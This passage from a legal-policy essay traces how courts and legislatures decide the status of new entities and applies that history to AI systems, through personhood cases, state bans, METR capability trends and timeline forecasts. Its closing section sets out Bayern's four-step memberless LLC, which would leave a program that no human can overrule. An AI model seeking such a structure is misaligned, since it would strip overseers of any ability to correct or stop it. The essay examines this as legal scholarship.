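A better distinction may be whether the people who would lose from a change know it beforehand. Future creditors of LLCs had no reason to organise against a bill in Wyoming, because they did not yet know they would be creditors. Husbands, railway companies and zoos knew what they stood to lose. This distinction fits more of the rows, but it nearly repeats the point about opposition, and the losers are easier to identify once the result is known.

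### What American judges look for

The legal scholar Nadia Banteka studied when American courts treat an artificial entity as a legal person. She searched the case law from 1809 onwards for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", excluded disputes about fetuses and abortion, and was left with 53 decisions. Ten came from the US Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. By her count, the judges relied on 32 different grounds.

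Judges most often relied on a statute that made the entity a person, as they did in 47 per cent of the decisions. In 40 per cent, they relied on the entity's right to sue and be sued, and in 15 per cent they read personhood into a statute that did not mention the entity. Scholars who write about AI personhood concentrate on autonomy, intelligence and awareness, but autonomy came up in 2 per cent of the decisions and the other two hardly at all. Banteka calls some of the judges' reasoning circular, because an entity can normally sue only if it is already a legal person. She concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and that legislators should hesitate before granting it.

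The finding about statutes helps explain the delays. If judges mostly look for a statute, an entity without one must usually wait for the legislature, as the lawyers for Colorado's elephants found.

The finding about autonomy is weaker evidence about AI. The 2 per cent figure represents one decision out of 53. The corporations and associations in such cases act only through people, so judges had little reason to ask whether the entity could think for itself. Banteka also counted how often judges mentioned a ground, which may differ from how much it mattered to them. She did not measure how long it took to settle any entity's status.

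### The pacing problem

Many writers explain the open rows more simply by saying that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. They call this the pacing problem. In *Making Order* (2007), Jasanoff traces the idea to Ogburn, who called it cultural lag. In his account, material conditions change first, and the laws and customs that suited the old conditions change later.

For injured workers he put the lag at about half a century, starting between 1850 and 1870 and ending in 1915. He could set the end date by counting the new laws, but for the start he had to decide when accidents had become so common that legislatures should have acted. Nobody had counted accidents in 1870, so he applied a modern death rate to that year's census and got 3,500 deaths, which he thought was enough. The start date is therefore partly a judgement about what the law ought to have been. *Theoretical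 inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received the idea, recounts that critics attacked it as subjective. The idea stayed popular anyway, partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

The best-known modern statement of the idea that law lags behind technology is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. In the foreword, the philosopher Peter French warns that if people let the lag increase, "it will grow exponentially". Kaal adds that American agencies now make rules more slowly than they used to because they have to produce more evidence and meet more legal requirements, but he does not measure the delay.

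The cases give little support to French's claim that delays are growing. Newer entities such as DAOs, driverless cars and trading algorithms had a general rule somewhere within ten years, much sooner than contracting software or the corporation. A weaker version of the claim may still hold. If technology is accelerating, eight years now may contain more change than 24 did in the 1970s, so a rule can arrive sooner and still be out of date. The status of every entity in the table that dates from 1981 or later is also still open, although some have had little time.

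Bennett Moses thinks the image of a race tells lawyers little about what actually goes wrong. She distinguishes four problems:

- A new activity may need a special law, as railways did because they were dangerous.
- An old rule may become uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule about the "mother" was clear.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. Laws against disability discrimination, for example, may not protect a healthy person whose genes carry a risk of disease.
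- The reason for a rule may disappear. Courts used to presume that a right to cross someone's land was personal unless its holder owned property nearby, which made little sense for a railway company.

An official can clear up an uncertainty in a rule with a letter, but if the rule's wording is plain, somebody has to amend it, which takes longer. This difference explains some delays better than a general theory that law is slow. The US road safety agency took 84 days to call Google's software the driver, but more than ten years to propose dropping the requirement for a brake pedal.

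Jasanoff's more basic objection is that the pacing problem treats inventors as active and lawmakers as reactive, when legal decisions help to determine what people invent and sell. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that judges could no more stop scientists from exploring the unknown than King Canute could command the tides. Jasanoff points out that his court recognised a new kind of commodity in the same decision, with huge consequences for investment and research. In her recent Oxford lectures she again rejected the usual view that law follows technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*.

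Several of the earlier cases support her. The LLC's inventor designed it clause by clause around a tax test, and London's first robotaxis have a human in the driver's seat because their operators licensed them as minicabs. Her objection is less useful to someone waiting for an answer. In 2025, for example, police in San Bruno could not ticket an empty driverless car, however much the law had influenced its design.

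### Old rules in the meantime

Courts usually have some law to apply while a question is open. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device, as Bennett Moses notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. She also describes the legal problems that new technology causes as "relatively rare and quite specific" (*Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, 2007). A Massachusetts court, for example, readily accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram.

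Leenes is also impressed by how well contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) have coped with change since Roman times, though he thinks some technologies may be disruptive enough to require new concepts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid law-making.

The earlier cases mostly support this. For example, partnership law covered unregistered DAOs, and Alabama's Supreme Court applied an 1872 statute to frozen embryos.

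But an old rule can be a bad one, as it was for married women and injured workers. Injured workers had the law of negligence throughout the half-century that Ogburn counted as a lag. When New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents, it found that 44 per cent of the victims had received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

### What thirteen rows can support

Legislators do not always act too late. Nevada passed its law on driverless cars nine years before driverless taxis opened to the general public. All 50 state legislatures also accepted the LLC, a new legal form, within 19 years.

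The cases cannot give a reliable average. For the twelve rows with a start date, the median time to settlement is 79 years, estimated with the method medical statisticians use for unfinished cases, but removing the row on English wives raises it to 296 years.

The 13 cases also cannot separate the seven explanations. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and 13 cases can show at most 13 of them. The cases also influenced one another. The DAO laws borrowed from the LLC, which had borrowed from the corporation, and Justice Douglas cited ships when he argued for the rights of nature. The sample leaves out most entities that fitted an existing category from the start.

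Tables of "regulatory lag" that give one figure for each technology and state no method deserve even less trust. Their figures are not evidence, however widely copied, because the reader cannot tell when the author started or stopped counting. The count could start at the invention, the first sale or the first accident, and end at the first ruling or at settlement. For driverless cars, those choices alone can produce any answer from nine years early to more than 17 years late.

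## What has law already decided about AI systems?

Courts and legislatures have so far treated AI systems as objects for which a person or company is responsible. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's rules did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was, in the tribunal's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

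Juries have to find a responsible person too. In Benavides v. Tesla, which Alexander and colleagues cite, a Florida jury in August 2025 assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash to the driver, one-third to Tesla, and none to the driving software, which was not a defendant. California has gone further by statute. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reports that defendants there can no longer escape a civil claim by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

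Saudi Arabia is an apparent exception. In 2017 it announced at a technology conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any documents to support this. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

The law is less clear about what kind of object an AI system is. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that some states have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which have very different liability rules.

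### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament came closest to proposing a different legal status. In February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for paying for any damage they caused. The concern was that if a robot that learned from experience hurt someone, the victim might not be able to prove that any human was at fault.

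More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and was wrong to think victims could not prove liability. They also argued that neither existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because a robot modelled on a natural person would have human rights, and one modelled on a company would need human beings to represent and direct it.

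The Commission never proposed the new status, and no AI system received it. In October 2020, three years and eight months after supporting the idea, the Parliament reversed itself, voting 626 to 25 for a resolution on liability which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Europe then returned to the question of which humans should pay, and in September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One, the AI liability directive, would have helped victims who sued for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

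The other directive, on product liability, became law in October 2024. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed it. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology's complexity would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone whose AI agent makes a ruinous investment will still have to rely on contract law or national rules on negligence.

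### The machine as inventor and author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested the legal status of AI systems in court more persistently than anyone else. He said that DABUS, a system he had built, had invented a food container and a flashing emergency light without human help. He named DABUS as the inventor on patent applications in several countries and claimed the patents for himself as its owner. He also tried to register copyright in a picture that he said another of his systems had made on its own.

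| Claim | Filed | Final decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as inventor, Britain | October 2018 | December 2023 | 5 years 2 months |
| AI as author, United States | November 2018 | March 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| AI as inventor, United States | July 2019 | April 2023 | 3 years 9 months |

Thaler lost all three cases. The British Supreme Court held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, and that owning a machine does not by itself give anyone a right to patent what it invents. In the American patent case, a federal appeals court relied on the statute's use of "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. In the copyright case, the appeals court pointed out that the Copyright Act refers to an author's lifespan, heirs and signature, none of which a machine has. The case ended when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

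The law moved faster than the table suggests. Each government office in the table first refused Thaler within 14 months, and appeals took up the rest of the time. But South Africa, which does not examine the substance of patent applications, granted him a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor the same year, but an appeal court overturned the decision less than nine months later.

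Quartz notes that the American courts relied on the wording of statutes rather than the Constitution, so Congress could change the result. The courts also did not decide how much a human must contribute when using AI as a tool, because Thaler insisted he had contributed nothing. British copyright law, by contrast, has since 1988 treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Contract law uses the same kind of attribution for electronic agents.

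### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output because users have a right to receive speech.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI. She let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, but only where they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came seven months after the suit was filed. It was a trial judge's preliminary view, and no appeal court reviewed it. The parties agreed to settle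 in January 2026.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech, because nobody expresses themselves when a model generates text. Other scholars disagree, and Quartz warns that if they prevail, laws limiting what AI systems may output would face the strictest constitutional scrutiny. That would greatly benefit AI companies, but it would not make a chatbot a person. The right would belong to the company or its users, as it does when a company publishes a newspaper. Anthropic, an AI company, has invoked its own freedom of speech in a dispute with the Pentagon, arguing that the government cannot force it to build tools it finds unconscionable.

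### Four states rule out personhood

Since 2022, four American states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. The first, in Idaho, was mainly about rivers and animals. LegiScan's *ID H0647* (2022) records that Idaho legislators introduced a bill on 16 February 2022 to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, soon had to replace it, apparently because "animals" could be read to include human beings and "inanimate objects" to include companies. The new version specified "nonhuman animals" and preserved the status of existing kinds of company.

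Idaho's *House Bill 720* (2022), which replaced an earlier bill, passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March, 30 days after it was introduced and 43 days after the original bill was introduced. Its main provision is that the things it lists "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

AI got little attention in the debates, which Liebman describes in detail. Nichols said that farming businesses, worried about animal rights, had raised the issue with her. One of her few AI examples was a planned Texas brothel whose robots were supposedly about to get workers' rights. A senator who supported the bill said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans and called her bill "proactive".

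Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reports that North Dakota enacted a general definition of "person" that leaves out AI in April 2023, after legislators narrowed a bill that also denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. A later article, *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023), traces the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

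Utah's 2024 law is closer to Idaho's. Under it, a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, animals, land, bodies of water, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent and at first laughed at it. He later told a committee that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, including a campaigner for the Great Salt Lake, but the House passed it 58 to 11.

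Tennessee was the first state to pass a law that dealt only with machines. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025) gives the text as introduced, which would also have defined "life" and counted an embryo as a human being. The narrower enacted version, summarised by FastDemocracy, provides that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine".

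| State | Introduced | Became law | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1 March 2022 | 31 March 2022 | 30 days | Ban on granting personhood |
| North Dakota | January 2023 | April 2023 | About 3 months | Definition of "person" |
| Utah | January 2024 | March 2024 | Under 3 months | Ban on granting or recognising personhood |
| Tennessee | 4 February 2025 | 23 April 2026 | Under 15 months | Definition of "person" |

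Tennessee's figure overstates how long legislators spent on the bill. According to PRIA's *Tennessee SB 0837*, the bill sat in a Senate subcommittee from March 2025 until March 2026. It then became law in about six weeks, passing the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2.

Published counts differ because some states forbid granting personhood to AI, while others only define "person" to exclude it. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah, because a definition tells judges how to read the word "person" in the state's statutes but does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* adds North Dakota but still lists Tennessee's bill as pending. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states, which is right if a definition is enough. It also counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022, including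 the states that passed them.

### Bills that go further

The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. An AI system could not marry, own property or serve as a company director. Anything it earned or produced would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but the bill has no rule for choosing between them if they are three different companies.

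The Ohio bill is one of the few that also deal with liability. The owner or user who directed the AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused, even through misuse, and the developer would be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not in itself excuse anyone from liability. But the bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" the system, so a developer might also count as an owner and be liable for more than defects. The bill was still in its first committee in late November 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse unless it passes before the two-year session ends on 31 December.

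Oklahoma's House passed a bill to deny AI legal personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by September. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar bill that September. It would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, while Republicans sponsored all four enacted laws.

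### Who wrote them, and why

Many of the bills share text, though they do not all come from one drafter. The Regulatory Review found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions and a list of 11 excluded categories from Utah's law. Another group of bills, in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, denies that AI can have consciousness or "similar traits of living beings". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all the bills, reports ample evidence of coordination between states and almost no organised opposition.

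Sponsors' reasons have changed as the bills spread. In Washington the motive was still environmental. Voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state representative responded with a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". Since 2025 more sponsors have talked about AI itself. Maynard wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Claggett argues on religious grounds that only humans bear the image of God, and he told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors also mention teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.

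Kalantry asked the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah statutes how they decide what a person is. She concluded that they test for human genetics, which fits their states' laws on embryos but gives no basis for treating a company as a person. Both statutes deal with this by making an exception for companies.

### What a quick denial leaves open

Idaho denied AI systems personhood 30 days after the bill was introduced, and no legislature has yet granted it. Among other nonhuman candidates, the fastest grant was Spain's to the Mar Menor lagoon, about three years after an ecological disaster there. The two times are not directly comparable because they are counted from different kinds of events. But counting from the first demand for personhood would not make Idaho look slower, because its legislature refused personhood before anyone in the state had asked for it. Legislatures can also grant a status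 quickly when nobody objects, as Wyoming did with the LLC.

The laws denying AI personhood are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, although The Regulatory Review describes them as closing the question permanently. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the elephant cases, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers.

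None of the four laws prevents a legislature from protecting AI systems in other ways. Alexander and colleagues point out that welfare laws protect animals even though animals are legally objects.

The four laws also do not settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. A victim in Idaho cannot sue the system, and could not before 2022 either, so they still have to work out whether to sue the developer, the company that deployed it or the user. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a July 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, considered whether giving some AI systems legal personality, which the exclusion statutes rule out, might help where an autonomous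 system causes harm and no person is liable, but it made no proposal.

The four laws also don't address whether software can run a company. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from being directors or managers, but AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws contain no such rule. Liebman cites a scholar, Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. Such a company would be a legal person, though the software making its decisions would not.

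## Could institutions settle the position of advanced AI in time?

Courts can use existing rules to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot or a trading program does, and those rules would also work for faster versions. Better AI therefore does not by itself mean that the law must change by a certain date. Forecasts of AI progress matter here only if they predict systems that those rules would handle badly.

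An AI agent that holds money and keeps contracts running for years could be a new kind of entity that needs a legal status. Suppose a widower gives an agent £50,000 to run a mail-order business, and it rents a warehouse for five years and hires drivers. The contracts are his because he uses the system. If he dies in the second year, his executors inherit a business that no living person has managed, and the landlord will want to know whether the agent can still sign contracts on anyone's behalf.

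Software that no identifiable person directs would be harder to deal with. Users of bZx could sue a founder whose name they knew. If the founders had been anonymous or dead, and the software had paid its own hosting bills, the users might have had nobody worth suing.

A system could also have a serious claim to moral status, meaning that what happens to it would matter for its own sake. Deciding who pays for the damage it causes would not resolve that claim.

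### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to predict the model's chance of success from how long the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which that chance is 50 per cent.

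By May 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown METR's test tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons (the length of human work a model can complete) above 16 hours. On 20 November it published new measurements, using a set that includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach a full working year in about the summer of 2028. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

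A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. B2C2's trading program ran unattended in 2017, although it could do only one thing. So an agent doesn't need a long horizon to hold money and make contracts, but people will trust it with more complicated business if it has one.

Outside checks support the trend in time horizons more than the exact length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the present rate that would move the 2028 date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed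 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it appears on METR's chart.

AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for its researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. People also beat the models at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

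In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) thinks METR's tasks are badly misleading about real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do jobs assigned by their staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates drawn from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer.

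If real work followed METR's doubling rate, a gap of that size would delay every date taken from the chart by about a year and a half. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. If he is right, the chart's dates are of little use for planning, though his evidence is only four months of data from one company. His choice of 80 per cent suits the legal question better than METR's headline figure, because a landlord, for example, would be unlikely to accept a tenant that gets half its jobs wrong.

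### Forecasts of automated research

Several forecasts concern AI that can do AI research. Such AI could speed up the development of systems that raise new legal questions, even if it raises none itself.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a 2025 scenario called AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

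The group used several methods. It extended recent trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the trend. In its own model of AI progress, the runs that matched the latest evidence gave a median of February 2027. The most influential evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic required METR to redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

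These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029, his forecast three months earlier, to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that it was unclear what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By November the group had been surprised again, inferring an acceleration that even its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

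In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Company goals are not neutral forecasts, but they have lately been more accurate than sceptics might expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months took six to 18. If OpenAI's plan slipped in the same proportion, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

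The main evidence on moral status is *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey that Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad carried out in early 2025. They asked 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. These estimates are informed opinion, and the respondents had no agreed test for experience in a machine.

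| What arrives | Basis | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that finish year-long tasks half the time | METR's trend, extended | About summer 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project's trends and model | February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's goal | March 2028 |
| AI for all white-collar work | AI Futures Project's judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Digital minds | Median of 67 specialists | 20% by 2030, 65% by 2100 |

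None of these forecasts covers software that nobody directs. Whether such software exists depends less on its ability than on whether someone chooses to release it and leave it running without direction, which people could already do with modest software.

### The delays beside the forecasts

Twelve of the past cases compared earlier have a known start date. The next table shows how many of them reached each stage within a given time. It also shows the year in which that time would end for AI, counting from either 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or 2028, the date of OpenAI's goal.

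| Time allowed | Ends, from 2022 | Ends, from 2028 | First ruling | General rule | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2024 | 2030 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 years | 2027 | 2033 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 years | 2032 | 2038 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 20 years | 2042 | 2048 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

If the count starts in 2022, AI reaches the five-year mark in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. By that age, two-thirds of the earlier entities had a first ruling and a third had a general rule, but only the United Nations had a settled status. Starting the count in 2028 appears to give lawmakers six more years, but it assumes that they will do nothing useful before the system exists. Lawmakers sometimes do act early, as Nevada did with its law on driverless cars.

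The last figure in the table slightly understates the law's record, because three of the twelve entities are less than 20 years old. Without them, the figure is two settlements in nine.

A refusal counts as a ruling, so in one respect AI systems got a ruling sooner than the entities in the table. Idaho ruled out AI personhood in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and the American rule on contracts made by software dates from 1999. But the start date is again open to argument. For rivers, the count began with Stone's 1972 article. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, describes an equivalent for AI, a 1983 paper in which Marshal Willick asked whether computers might become persons under American constitutional law, as corporations had. Counted from Willick's paper, the first ruling took 39 years, five more than for rivers.

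The twelve entities differ in ways that matter here but don't show up in a total. For AI agents that make contracts, the nearest precedents are contracting software and trading algorithms. The general rules for these took 24 and ten years respectively, but they now exist, and the remaining problems are narrower, such as mistakes and users who have died. Courts can deal with problems of that size in a few years. Singapore's highest court, for example, ruled on the mispriced ether less than three years after the trades.

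Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are the closest precedent for software that nobody directs. The first statute on DAOs came within two years of their appearance, and after ten years their legal status still varies by state. If advanced AI followed a similar pace from 2028, it would have its first statute by 2030, and its status would still vary by state in 2038.

The relevant cases for moral claims are married women, rivers and captive animals. After the first demand, a general rule took 26 years for married women, 36 for rivers and nine for captive animals, where the rule was a refusal. If a digital mind existed in 2030 and its advocates made their first demand that year, the same delays would put a general rule in 2056, 2066 or 2039.

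### Which route is quickest?

Each legal route has produced both fast and slow decisions.

| Route | Fast example | Slow example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | UN's legal personality: just over 4 months from the question | AI as author, United States: 7 years 4 months | The parties, and usually lower courts |
| One legislature's statute | Idaho's ban on AI personhood: 30 days | Alaska's law on limited liability companies (LLCs): 19 years from the first bill | One state or country |
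| Agency interpretation | Google's software as driver: 84 days | Tax status of the LLC: 11 years | Those the agency regulates |
| Uniform or model law | American act on electronic transactions: about 2 years to draft | UN model law on automated contracting: 6 years | Nobody, until a legislature adopts it |
| Treaty | UN convention on electronic contracts: over 7 years from adoption to force | Mandatory code for crewless ships: 14 years, if on schedule | States that join |

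Most of the quick decisions applied to few people or to a narrow question. The letter on Google's software, for instance, covered only one company's design. A treaty can bind many countries, but treaties take so long that one begun today would probably come into force after most of the forecast dates.

The LLC is the best example of routes working together, since a state statute and a tax ruling led 48 more states to allow LLCs within eight years. If an American body gave an equally persuasive answer about AI in 2027 and the states copied it at the same rate, the country would have a common rule in about 2035. But no agency has that kind of authority over the legal status of AI systems.

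A small jurisdiction can have more influence than its size suggests if others must recognise the legal entities it creates. In *Robot Rules* (2019), Turner cites the lawyer Thomas Burri, who argued that an AI system given legal personality in one European Union country might be able to operate in all of them. In the Überseering case of 2002, the EU's Court of Justice required Germany to recognise a company validly formed in the Netherlands. Countries can refuse such recognition on grounds of public policy, but the court reads that exception narrowly. It is doubtful that the court would read it as narrowly for a new kind of person as for an ordinary company. Utah has already tried to close this route by forbidding its public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood.

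### Will courts act alone?

Novelli and colleagues think courts are unlikely to make an AI system a legal person without legislation. They start from Banteka's finding that American judges mostly look for a statute, and no statute supports personhood for AI. Judges also ask whether an entity is really a group of people, which an AI system is not. In cases without a statute, judges' grounds vary so much that Novelli and colleagues find the results hard to predict.

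They see a further obstacle in Europe. Both the AI Act (the EU's main statute on AI) and the rules on defective products treat an AI system as a product that somebody makes and is responsible for. A judge who declared an AI system a legal person would contradict several statutes.

Novelli and colleagues expect early cases to concern liability, intellectual property and consumer protection, and to come before lower courts. Here they follow Katherine Forrest, who thinks trial judges may be more flexible than appeal courts. If courts ever recognise an AI system on their own initiative, Novelli and colleagues think it will be after such systems have exercised rights and filled social roles for a long time, as corporations did.

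Thaler's defeats, the elephant cases and the long practice behind the legal status of Hindu idols all fit this argument. Some courts have moved sooner, such as those that recognised the Atrato River in Colombia and a chimpanzee in Argentina, so the argument is strongest for American and European courts. It is also about recognition in general, but courts are more willing to impose duties, as one did on Ooki DAO.

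The chapter's view of the technology has held up less well. Novelli and colleagues reason that sudden improvements in AI soon reach a plateau, so the debate may not need to deal with machines of human-level intelligence for the next five to 20 years. METR's measurements show no plateau so far on tasks with checkable answers. If AI systems take on social roles faster than Novelli and colleagues assumed, the long practice they think courts would want could also begin sooner.

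### A company with no members

It could begin inside a company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern suggested that the law of LLCs already let people give software most of the practical powers of a legal person. His method has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to act on a particular program's decisions.
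3. She transfers the program to the company, with the equipment and money it needs.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company without members.

The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, and no human has the power to overrule the program. Turner summarises the result as de facto personhood, which Bayern thought possible in certain American states. No legislature has to grant anything, and forming an LLC usually takes days, so this would be the fastest route if it works.

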